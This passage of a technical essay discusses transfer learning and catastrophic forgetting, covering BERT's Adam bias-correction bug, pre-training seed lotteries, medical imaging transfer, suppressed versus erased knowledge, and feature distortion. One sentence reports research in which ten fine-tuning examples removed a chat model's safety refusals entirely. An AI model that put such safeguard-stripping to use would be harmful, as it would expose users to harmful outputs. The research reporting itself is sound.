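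Zhang and colleagues also found a fault in the optimiser that could easily pass for negative transfer. Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares, and it moves each weight in proportion to m/√v. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first. Adam corrects this at step t by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ. BERT's original code left out the correction, which made each step too large by a factor of

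(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

This factor is about 6.5 at step 10, 3.2 at step 100 and 1.3 at step 1,000, so a run on a small dataset ends before the error has faded. On RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, 48% of the uncorrected runs finished below 55% accuracy, close to random guessing. On the full MNLI dataset of 392,000 examples, the correction made no difference. The failed runs had not fitted their training data, so overfitting was not the cause. The top-layer experiments all used the corrected Adam, so this fault does not explain the 14.2 points.

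BERT mostly recovered with more training, but some pre-trained features are harder to repair. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) built an artificial world of 5,175 cities in which they knew exactly what a model needed to learn. They pre-trained 278 copies of a small transformer, differing only in their initial weights and the order of the data, on statements such as the distance between two cities. Each city appeared only as a code, so the model had to infer a map from these statements. They fine-tuned each copy to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The fine-tuning examples never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the main test did.

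The copies' final pre-training losses were within 5% of each other, and after fine-tuning their median accuracy on new unmixed examples was 89%. On mixed examples, their accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Pre-training loss predicted this accuracy poorly, since the 27 copies with the lowest loss included only 2 of the 15 best.

Objective mismatch can't account for this range, because all 278 copies had the same objective, data and architecture. A mismatch may have held all of them back, but chance events during pre-training made some much better starting points than others. The choice of optimiser can also affect how good a starting point a model is. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), models pre-trained with the Muon optimiser always reached a lower loss than those pre-trained with AdamW. But beyond a certain amount of pre-training data, the AdamW models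 did better in fine-tuning, on a measure that combines learning with forgetting.

Besides measuring correlations, Yang and Park changed the features directly. In a separate version of the experiment, they fed each city's true coordinates into the network during pre-training and fine-tuning, and accuracy on mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%. Coordinates shuffled among the cities did not improve accuracy. They also trained two poor copies to match the internal features of a good one, which raised the poor copies' accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the good copy's outputs left accuracy at about 7%.

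The imitation result also held in small language models. Pythia-160M has ten public versions that differ only in their random seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned the worst of these on facts about invented people and places, then asked it questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy was 22% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40% when the model also imitated a better version's features. A control that imitated its own original features reached 26%.

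In another of their experiments, they removed every statement linking the Americas to the rest of the world from the pre-training data, so the model learned two maps with no fixed relation between them. None of 30 fine-tuning runs got above 20% on mixed examples, but 216 of the 278 ordinary copies did no better. Fine-tuning on the missing statements did not make up for leaving them out of pre-training. The maps stayed separate, and accuracy stayed at about 11%.

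A missing feature is sometimes easier to add. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can learn one new feature while keeping the old ones. The number of examples needed grows with the size of the input but not with the number of features already learned, whereas training from scratch needs more examples for each extra feature. The two results may differ because the theorem covers adding a feature to a set that already works, while joining the maps meant rearranging what the model had learned.

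### Whether the harm outweighs the help

When labels are scarce, training from scratch works so poorly that a pre-trained model can outperform it even with many unsuitable features. Yosinski and colleagues trained their eight-layer network on smaller versions of ImageNet and got 38% accuracy with 250 images per class. With 5 to 100 images per class, training failed to converge and accuracy was about 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes.

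Medical images provide a test with many more labels and a large mismatch. *Transfusion* (Raghu et al., 2019) compared networks starting from ImageNet weights with networks starting from random ones on about 250,000 retinal photographs. The measure was AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. ResNet-50 scored 96.7% with pre-training and 96.4% without, and four much smaller networks gained at most 0.1 points. With only 5,000 images, pre-training helped ResNet-50 more, raising its AUC from 92.2% to 94.6%.

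*Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) interprets these results as evidence that the mismatch between everyday and medical images inhibits transfer. That may be right, but Raghu and colleagues did not vary the mismatch alone. The medical tasks also had larger images and far fewer classes than ImageNet, and the full datasets were big enough to train a good network from scratch.

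Further experiments showed where the remaining benefit came from. Features stayed close to their pre-trained form mainly in the lowest layers, and copying just the first layer brought the largest single gain in training speed. Artificial edge detectors in that layer worked equally well. Another test used random weights with the same mean and variance as each pre-trained layer, which keeps the scale but destroys the features. With 10,000 retinal images, ResNet-50 scored 93.3% from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from the rescaled ones and 94.8% from the pre-trained ones. Most of that 1.5-point gain therefore did not require ImageNet features.

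On chest X-rays, the effect varied by disease. Pre-training improved the detection of edema, fluid in the lungs, in all five networks that Raghu and colleagues tested. For consolidation, where lung tissue fills with fluid or other material, pre-training lowered AUC by 1.0 to 2.0 points in four of the five. This could be negative transfer for one disease, but each figure is an average of only three runs, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Across all five diseases, ResNet-50 had an average AUC of 83.2% with pre-training and 83.5% without.

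Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021), in *CheXtransfer*, repeated the chest X-ray comparison with 16 networks. They too found no gain for ResNet-50, but 12 of the 16 improved, and the average gain was about 1.5 points. The largest loss they mention is 0.2 points. They trained for only three epochs, while Raghu and colleagues used a schedule designed for more than 90, so part of the gain may again be faster learning. Ke and colleagues could also remove the final blocks of four pre-trained networks without a significant loss in performance, which shows that those blocks were unnecessary for X-rays but not that they were harmful.

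Even more extreme mismatches can be harmless. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026), networks trained first on images of random pixels and then on memorising random labels for other images. For some lengths of pre-training, time spent on random pixels was more useful than the same time spent on the downstream task. This experiment measured training speed, not accuracy on new examples. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports that brief pre-training on data from a different distribution can improve accuracy on the training examples and sometimes on new ones.

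There is also some evidence that pre-training can harm downstream performance. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) tests models on predicting the next step in a process from a record of earlier steps, which is far from ordinary text. The smallest models trained from scratch scored higher than much larger fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and Qwen-3. These models differed in both size and pre-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026), which covers recordings of brain activity, has a better design because it compares each architecture with and without pre-training at six training set sizes. In chemistry, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites several earlier reports of negative transfer, including some from pre-training on molecular graphs.

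Much of the evidence against mismatched pre-training compares it with better pre-training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) finds that a model trained on data from a field only during fine-tuning must be larger to match one that also trained on such data during pre-training. This is a good reason to reduce the mismatch, but it is not evidence of negative transfer.

Wang and colleagues' experiment with deliberately wrong source labels provides the clearest causal evidence for this argument, though it did not test pre-training itself. A growers' association with 50 leaf photographs has more reason to expect a mismatched model to learn slowly or unevenly than to expect a model trained from random weights to do better.

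## What counts as catastrophic forgetting

Research on catastrophic forgetting goes back to an experiment with simple arithmetic. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks: The Sequential Learning Problem*, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, such as 1 + 4 and 9 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that contain a 2 and tested it on both sets during this training.

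*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a network that learned to add one to other numbers and was then trained to add two. Within five rounds of training on the twos, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of them right. In a second experiment, a network learned one list of word pairs and then another with the same first words. It forgot the first list far more abruptly than people do. It learned both lists easily when trained on them together, so it had enough capacity for both.

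Forgetting can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned to output 2 when x₁ = x₂ = 1, with both weights at 1. It then trains on a single new example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a correct output of 3. Because x₂ = 0, the gradient changes only w₁, which rises to 3, and the output for the old example becomes 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but training on the new example alone never changes w₂.

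### Four kinds of loss

"Catastrophic forgetting" now covers at least four kinds of loss, and each needs its own measure. In the table, a positive number means adaptation did damage.

| What gets worse | Measure |
|---|---|
| Fit to the pre-training data | Loss on pre-training data after adaptation, minus the loss before |
| Other abilities | Accuracy on another task before adaptation, minus the accuracy after |
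| Accuracy on shifted inputs | L_ood after adaptation, minus L_ood before |
| Knowledge useful for the new task | Accuracy on the new task of a linear probe on the original features, minus that of a probe on the adapted features, both trained with plenty of labels |

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) use the first measure in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pre-trained a language model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much better at predicting mathematics but worse at predicting general text. In related experiments, they express the damage as an equivalent loss of pre-training data. A score of 90% means the fine-tuned model predicts general text only as well as if it had been pre-trained on 10% fewer tokens.

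Loss can rise without accuracy falling. If a model's probability for the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on every old question, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51 but accuracy stays at 100%. A model can also lose an ability while its average loss barely changes. If the ability matters for only one pre-training token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens rises by 3, the average loss rises by 0.003.

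That is why other abilities need separate tests, and even those can hide damage in an average. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare answers question by question. Their measure F is the share of questions that the model got right before further training and wrong after it. Some of those first answers were lucky guesses, so for questions with k options they subtract

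F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a is accuracy. The first factor estimates the share of lucky guesses before training, and the second is the share of wrong answers after it. Suppose a model takes 1,000 four-option questions and its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. If it lost 120 correct answers and gained 70, F is 12%. F_chance is 0.2/3 × 0.25, or about 1.7%, so the corrected figure is 10.3%, twice the drop in average accuracy. The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know an answer picks at random, and that its guesses before and after are independent.

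Accuracy on shifted inputs can fall without any damage to the backbone. A linear probe that the growers train on photographs taken at a laboratory bench might score 25% on field photographs, where zero-shot CLIP scored 34%. The probe leaves the backbone unchanged, so the growers suffer none of the other three losses. Full fine-tuning can cause the same kind of loss while also changing the features. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs made a pre-trained model worse at recognising sketches and other renditions.

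The last kind of loss is the hardest to detect, because accuracy on the new task usually rises while it happens. Suppose CLIP has a feature that responds to the texture of rust spots, and the background in the growers' 50 photographs happens to predict the disease. Fine-tuning might weaken the texture feature and still improve the classifier, because the new head can use the background instead. A researcher with thousands of extra labelled leaves could detect the damage by training one probe on the original features and another on the adapted features, then comparing their accuracy. The growers don't have enough labels to do this.

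A worse fit to the pre-training data may be acceptable to someone who cares only about the new task. The growers will never use CLIP to match captions with holiday photographs, and preventing this loss can reduce accuracy on leaves. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, trained a network on ImageNet and then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers in turn. A strong penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks preserved those tasks better than the other methods they compared. But with that penalty, the network reached only 38.3% accuracy on the birds when it was trained on them, against 54.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, and 42.1% against 56.9% on the scenes. The growers should worry more about the last two kinds of loss, which affect the leaves they want to diagnose.

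### Erased or suppressed

A model that stops giving right answers may have lost the knowledge (erasure) or may still have it but fail to use it (suppression). Davari and colleagues give an extreme example of suppression. If someone shuffled the order of a backbone's features, every old head would fail, because each of its weights would now multiply the wrong feature. But the features would be as informative as before, so a newly trained head would recover all the lost accuracy. Large weight changes, such as those fine-tuning can cause in BERT's top layers, are therefore poor evidence of forgetting.

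Representation forgetting is the drop in a linear probe's accuracy on the old task when a probe is trained before and after the new training. In experiments, it was often small even where ordinary accuracy fell heavily. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) calls forgetting at the output "shallow" and forgetting that remains after a new probe is trained "deep". In the paper's experiments, pre-trained networks had almost no deep forgetting, even when the new training included only a few examples from old tasks.

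Mai and colleagues identified more exactly which classes lose accuracy. They took classifiers trained on a full set of classes, fine-tuned them on about half of those classes in a new image style, and tested them on all the classes in that style. For example, they fine-tuned a network trained on ImageNet photographs on sketches of half its classes. Accuracy collapsed on the absent classes, those left out of fine-tuning.

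To recover them, they added one constant, γ, to the score of every absent class:

ŷ = argmax_c [w_c · f(x) + γ·1(c is absent)]

Here f(x) is the feature vector, w_c holds the head's weights for class c, and 1(…) equals 1 for classes absent from fine-tuning and 0 for the others. The classifier picks the class with the highest total. Suppose fine-tuning covered rust but not scab or blight, and a photograph of scab gets scores of 6 for rust, 4 for scab and 1 for blight. The classifier wrongly predicts rust. With γ = 3 the scores become 6, 7 and 4, and it predicts scab. A photograph of rust with scores of 9, 3 and 2 is still classified correctly, since its scores become 9, 6 and 5. With γ = 7 they would become 9, 10 and 9, and the classifier would wrongly predict scab.

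If the photograph of scab had scored 6, 1 and 4 instead, no value of γ would raise scab above blight. A constant can correct a general bias against the absent classes, but it can't restore a lost distinction between them, so if it works, that is evidence that the model kept those distinctions.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the fine-tuned classes, then on the absent ones. Mai and colleagues had two ways to choose γ without images of the absent classes. One uses the average gap between the scores for fine-tuned and absent classes on the training images. The other treats some fine-tuned classes as absent and finds the γ that balances accuracy between them and the rest.

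| Model | ImageNet classes as art or sketches | Eight varied datasets (CLIP) | Office-Home (everyday objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 / 23.8 | 59.3 / 57.4 | 61.8 / 65.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3 / 3.5 | 86.4 / 39.1 | 88.3 / 22.4 |
| With γ from the score gap | 80.3 / 30.5 | 85.3 / 48.2 | 87.7 / 44.9 |
| With γ from pretend-absent classes | 60.1 / 54.0 | 47.1 / 67.8 | 82.3 / 63.1 |
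| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 / 69.8 | 79.8 / 81.3 | 81.2 / 82.9 |

On Office-Home, the second method brought accuracy on the absent classes back to within 2.4 points of its original level. On the ImageNet classes, both methods raised absent-class accuracy above its original level. But γ is not easy to choose. On the eight datasets, the second method lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned classes by 39 points and overall accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%, slightly below what it was before fine-tuning.

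The features had mostly improved. When Mai and colleagues ignored the head and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average features, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5% on the ImageNet variants and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home. The head could also still tell the absent classes apart, which follows from the cross-entropy gradient. On a photograph of rust, one gradient step changes the weights of each absent class by −η·p_c·f(x), where p_c is the probability the model gives that class. These changes all point in the same direction, so the scores of the absent classes mostly fall together.

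The gains shrank when fine-tuning covered few classes, and Adam and similar optimisers did noticeable damage unless the learning rate was small. Freezing the head during fine-tuning lowered the nearest-average accuracy on Office-Home from 73.7% to 69.5%. This loss is in the features, so no constant can repair it. The tests used only the new image style, so they don't measure what the networks lost on the original photographs.

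### Suppressed knowledge in language models

A language model must infer its task from the prompt. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argue that fine-tuning skews this inference but leaves the underlying ability in place. They found that a different prompt can recover abilities that seemed lost.

Fine-tuning can lower a model's score on a task without reducing its ability to do the task. Suppose a model recognises every translation request and translates 90% of them correctly. After fine-tuning on question answering, it recognises only 20% of the requests. It still translates 90% of those correctly but gets the rest wrong, so its score falls to 18%. A prompt that made the task unmistakable would bring the score back to 90%. Harmon and colleagues saw something similar in models with extra training on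 code. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model might answer and then continue into code, which made the answer hard to extract. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it fails to produce.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed a test in which the model could not simply relearn what it had lost. They pre-trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, including a birthday, a university and an employer, and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

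To test whether the model still contained the facts, they briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday gives no information about another's, so this retraining could restore the model's ability to answer the questions but could not teach it the missing facts. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model after the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% when they did so at the end. They call this "spurious forgetting", meaning that the model retains the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

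They also trained a chat model on ten examples that undid its safety training. Its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%, and then training it on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of suppression, because refusing is a general behaviour that ten examples might teach from scratch.

Suppressed facts can even return without retraining on old data. Palit, Draye and colleagues (*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, 2026) pre-trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other details came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details came only from B's lists. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined, although the fine-tuning data never included group A.

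The collapse resembled the bias in the image classifiers. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores for all of group A's facts in the same direction, towards the answers on B's lists. For each attribute, Palit and colleagues computed the average change in scores over group A and subtracted it from the scores for every fact. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

They attribute the recovery to the network's normalisation layers, which hold the overall size of the features fixed. A large shared shift therefore shrinks the part of the features that distinguishes one fact from another. At first this helps with the new facts, because the model's guesses about each one are wrong. Once the model has learned each fact, the shrinkage hurts its predictions, so training reverses the shift.

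They found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pre-trained on real text. The model recovered when the new facts were arbitrary details about invented people, but not when they were the manufacturers of real products, where the kind of product helps predict the answer and the common shift stays useful. Even then, removing one direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

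### What would show erasure

Failed prompts can't prove that an adapted model has lost knowledge, because another prompt might still elicit it and show that it survived. Comparing the adapted model with a reference model that never had the knowledge gives better evidence. If the knowledge is gone, a probe should recover no more of it from the adapted model's features than from the reference model's, and the adapted model should take as long to relearn it as the reference model takes to learn it.

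The reference matters because a probe can succeed on a model that has no old knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tests methods for making an image classifier forget one class. A network retrained without that class never predicted it, yet a linear probe on the network's features identified 45.1% of the class's images, because features learned from other classes were enough. A 45% probe score on an adapted model may therefore not be evidence that old knowledge survived.

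Relearning is an older test. French describes it as a measure of "savings", which can be written as

savings = 1 − T_adapted / T_reference

where T is the training time needed to learn the old material. If the adapted model needs 20 passes and the reference model 100, savings are 80%, so much of the knowledge was still there. Early networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it quickly, but later work found cases where the loss went deeper.

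By these standards, the calibration study and the prompting and biography results mostly show suppression. The 4% of facts that Zheng and colleagues failed to recover may have been erased, or the brief retraining may have been imperfect. The slow decline in Palit and colleagues' experiments is a better candidate for erasure because it remained after they removed the common shift, though another correction might still reverse it.

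A model with no spare capacity probably also has to overwrite something when it learns a new task. Marek and colleagues pre-trained a model with only 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, which nearly filled its capacity, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. The model could not reach the target loss on Spanish under a strong penalty for changing its old predictions, and under a weak penalty it reached the target but forgot severely. The experiment measured only the model's predictions, not what remained in its features.

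Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to demonstrating erasure in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They pre-trained small models on an invented grammar in which each symbol could expand in, for example, six equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the other three. But they could still use the dropped expansions as context for predictions, and their features still represented all six as equivalent, until fine-tuning had gone on for orders of magnitude longer. Then the features for the dropped expansions began to separate from those for the kept ones, as if they stood for different symbols. At about the same time, the models' predictions got worse when a dropped expansion appeared earlier in the text.

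Lowering the learning rate tenfold delayed the two stages unequally, the change in behaviour about tenfold and the damage to the features about a hundredfold. Luo, Lee and colleagues infer that the gradient steadily drives the change in behaviour, while random fluctuations slowly add up to damage the features.

In a repeat of the test, a model pre-trained on English and French was fine-tuned only on English. It stopped writing French long before step 100, while its predictions of English improved. Its features for French deteriorated only after about step 100. If French text returned to the training data before that point, the model recovered its French immediately, but if the text returned later, the model relearned French much less readily.

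## Whether few labels cause forgetting

Many experiments on forgetting used thousands of training examples, while the growers have 50. A common view is that such a small dataset makes forgetting more likely, because the model overfits the examples and overwrites what it knew. The argument has four premises:

1. A few labels leave most of the model's weights undetermined.
2. Training therefore fits accidents of the sample, such as a grey table behind every photograph of rust.
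3. Fitting these accidents changes the pre-trained features.
4. The model needed the features it lost.

There is some truth in each premise. The argument also needs each one to lead to the next, and those links are much weaker.

### Undetermined weights

Few labels leave the weights undetermined, but so do many large datasets. The growers' 50 photographs give at most 500 equations for 86 million weights. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, which give 500,000 equations for the about 25 million weights of a ResNet-50. If undetermined weights were enough to cause forgetting, CIFAR-10's 5,000 labels per class would not prevent it.

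Undetermined weights can even protect old knowledge. In a linearised network, plain gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the answers on the training examples. The growers' photographs supply at most 500 such directions, and the weights keep their pre-trained values in every other direction. Training on a small dataset also tends to take few gradient steps. With ten photographs per step and 20 passes through the data, the growers would take 100 steps. This is consistent with Luo, Zhang and colleagues' finding that few-shot fine-tuning barely changed the weights.

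Small weight changes can still cause forgetting. Training on a single new example can spoil an old answer if both depend on the same weight. The number of undetermined weights is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model will forget, which depends on how far the weights move and what else relies on them.

### Failed training, poor generalisation and forgetting

A fine-tuned model can score badly for reasons that have nothing to do with lost knowledge, and each problem needs a different test.

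| Problem | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Failed training | High loss even on the training examples, often in some runs but not others |
| Poor generalisation | Low loss on the training examples, many errors on new examples of the same task |
| Forgetting | An old ability is worse after adaptation than before |

Researchers often confused these problems in early work on BERT. Its results on small datasets varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed, and researchers usually attributed this to catastrophic forgetting and a shortage of training data. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, tested both explanations on the 24-layer version of BERT. They counted a run as failed if the model did no better than always giving the most common answer.

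On RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the failed runs ended with a training loss of about 0.69. That is −ln(1/2), the loss of a model that gives each of the two answers a probability of 1/2. The failed models had not fitted their training data, as in Zhang, Wu and colleagues' experiments.

Mosbach and colleagues did find forgetting, however. They measured how well three failed and three successful models could still fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text, which was part of BERT's pre-training data. The failed models had become much worse at it. They then restored the pre-trained weights layer by layer, starting from the top, and found that restoring around 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the original ability. The successful models showed the same pattern, but their ability had declined much less.

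Mosbach and colleagues conclude that failed training caused the forgetting, not the reverse. In a failed run, the gradients were large in the top layers and almost zero in the lower ones. Training therefore kept changing the top layers, but the model did not learn the task. In a successful run, the gradients were also small for about 70 steps, but then grew until they were nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run.

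To test the effect of dataset size, Mosbach and colleagues drew 1,000 training examples from each of three larger datasets, QNLI, MRPC (a paraphrase task) and CoLA (a grammar task), and fine-tuned BERT on each sample with 25 random seeds. After the usual three epochs, many more runs had failed than with the full data. But three epochs of 1,000 examples are only about 190 steps, compared with nearly 20,000 on the full version of QNLI, the largest of the three. When they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, which for QNLI meant going through the same 1,000 examples about 314 times, the scores varied almost as little as with all the data. No run failed on QNLI or MRPC, and only one failed on CoLA.

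Scores on new examples were still lower on all three tasks than with the full data. Fewer labels made the models generalise worse, and too few training steps made them unstable.

So many repetitions did not make overfitting steadily worse on RTE, where accuracy on held-out examples did not fall even when the training loss reached 0.00001. Mosbach and colleagues therefore recommend a small learning rate, the bias correction missing from BERT's original version of Adam, and 20 epochs of training. The table gives average scores over 25 runs. Mixout is a method that its designers credited with preventing forgetting.

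| Method | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT recipe | 50.9 | 84.0 | 45.6 |
| Mixout | 65.3 | 87.8 | 51.9 |
| Longer training with corrected Adam | 67.3 | 90.3 | 62.1 |

Longer training also made the results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation between runs on CoLA from 25.6 points to 1.8. Mixout produced the best single run on RTE, at 74.4% against 71.1%, but a method with no special protection against forgetting had the best average on every task.

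This is strong evidence that forgetting didn't cause BERT's failed runs, but weaker evidence about the growers' problem, because 1,000 examples is 20 times what they have. Also, Mosbach and colleagues tested hidden-word prediction only on models trained on all of RTE. Their experiment with fewer labels measured only performance on the new task, so it can't show whether fewer labels led to more forgetting.

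It is reasonable to worry that a model will fit chance patterns in a small sample, but doing so is neither sufficient nor necessary for forgetting. The growers' classifier could learn that a grey table means rust, but a linear probe could learn the same rule without changing any weights in the backbone, as long as the frozen features respond to the table. Fine-tuning can also damage features even when the labels are perfect.

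### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain how this happens using networks that can only compute weighted sums. A version with three weights is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the model predicts

f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where v is the head and b₁ and b₂ are the backbone. The right answer is always x₁ + x₂. Pre-training has already found the right feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the model only has to learn that v = 1. The head starts at 0.25, and there is one training example, with x = (1, 0) and a correct answer of 1.

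A linear probe keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and raises v to 1. It is then right for every input.

Full fine-tuning changes all three weights. Its prediction for the training example is vb₁, so the loss is (vb₁ − 1)². If the gradient steps are extremely small, the weights change at the rates

dv/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)b₁

db₁/dt = −2(vb₁ − 1)v

db₂/dt = 0

The weight b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is zero in the only training example. Multiplying the first rate by v and the second by b₁ gives the same result, so v² and b₁² always change by equal amounts. The difference v² − b₁² therefore keeps its starting value of 0.25² − 1², or −0.9375. Training stops when vb₁ = 1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives

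v² − 1/v² = −0.9375

which leads to v ≈ 0.80 and b₁ ≈ 1.25. The training example now gets exactly the right answer. But for x = (0, 1) the model predicts vb₂ ≈ 0.80, when the right answer is 1.

Fine-tuning strengthened the feature for inputs like the training example but did not change it for other inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. The head then settled at a value that suits only the strengthened part. A new head could not fully correct the distortion. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the best possible head has an expected squared error of about 0.025 on the changed feature, compared with zero on the original.

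The label in this example is correct and the rule x₁ + x₂ fits it, so the failure doesn't come from a chance error in the sample. The number of labels isn't the problem either, because a million correct examples with x₂ = 0 would lead to the same weights. Adding one example at (0, 1) would make b₁ and b₂ change equally, and the model would be right everywhere. The range of inputs covered matters more than the number of examples, although a small set will usually cover less.

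The damage also depends on where the head starts.

| Starting v | Final v | Final b₁ | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1.82 |

If the head is already correct, the loss is zero and fine-tuning does not change the backbone. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the head first, as a linear probe, and then fine-tuning the whole network.

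They prove a general result for a linear backbone with k features and a linear head. The training inputs span only some of the possible input directions, and features for inputs at right angles to all of those never change. Under mild conditions, the error of fine-tuning on shifted inputs satisfies

√L_ood ≥ √σ · [(cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε]

Here w is the correct set of overall weights, ε bounds the error in the pre-trained features, and φ measures how far the starting head is from the correct one. θ is the angle between the pre-trained features and the directions missing from the training data, and σ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.

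When the pre-trained features are perfect, ε is zero and a linear probe makes no error on shifted inputs. Fine-tuning from a zero or random head has some error throughout training, so stopping early can't remove it. The number of labels does not appear in the formula and matters only through the directions that the training inputs cover.

### Ten tests on shifted images

Kumar and colleagues then compared full fine-tuning with linear probes on real images. They used a ViT-Base from CLIP for the ImageNet tests and pre-trained ResNet-50 networks for the other tests. They chose the training settings using ordinary held-out images, then tested each model on a shifted set. The table gives percent accuracy on the shifted images.

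| Training images | Shifted test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, a different collection of similar objects | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30, broad classes such as fruit | Other subtypes of the same classes | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17, animals such as black bears | Other subtypes, such as polar bears | 77.8 | 82.2 |
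| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| Satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a close imitation of ImageNet | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, unusually difficult photographs | 27.8 | 45.7 |

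The probe did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets and had a higher average (66.2% against 59.3%). The two exceptions closely imitate the training images. On ordinary new images, fine-tuning had the higher average (85.1% against 82.9%). The probe's lead on shifted images suggests that changing the backbone reduced the fine-tuned models' accuracy on those images.

Training the head first gave the highest average accuracy on both ordinary images (85.7%) and shifted ones (68.9%). On all ten shifted sets, it did at least as well as fine-tuning. On Entity-30 it scored 62.3%, slightly less than the probe, but the difference is within the margin of error.

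To check whether overfitting late in training explained fine-tuning's lower accuracy, Kumar and colleagues chose each method's stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test images. Fine-tuning improved to 61.3%, still below the probe's 67.1%.

They also measured how far fine-tuning on Living-17 moved the features. The average distance was 0.0188 for ordinary images and 0.0167 for shifted images. The first is larger, as the theory predicts, but only by about 13%. In the three-weight example, the feature for the untrained input didn't move at all. Real networks share weights across all inputs, so features that the training images don't cover move almost as much as the rest.

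The effect of head-first training is better evidence for the theory, because head-first training changes only the starting head. But on Living-17 it also cut the movement of both sets of features to about 0.001, less than a fifteenth of the previous amount. The gain in accuracy could therefore come from smaller changes to the features as well as more even ones.

These models all learned from many labels, with training sets of about 20,000 to more than a million images, so feature distortion does not require scarce data. The smallest set, the DomainNet sketches, had the largest gap between the methods on shifted images, at 24 points. It was also the only set where the probe did better on ordinary images, scoring 89.4% against 84.5% for fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the small training set may explain the probe's advantage on ordinary images. That's possible, but the sketches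 differ from the other datasets in more than size.

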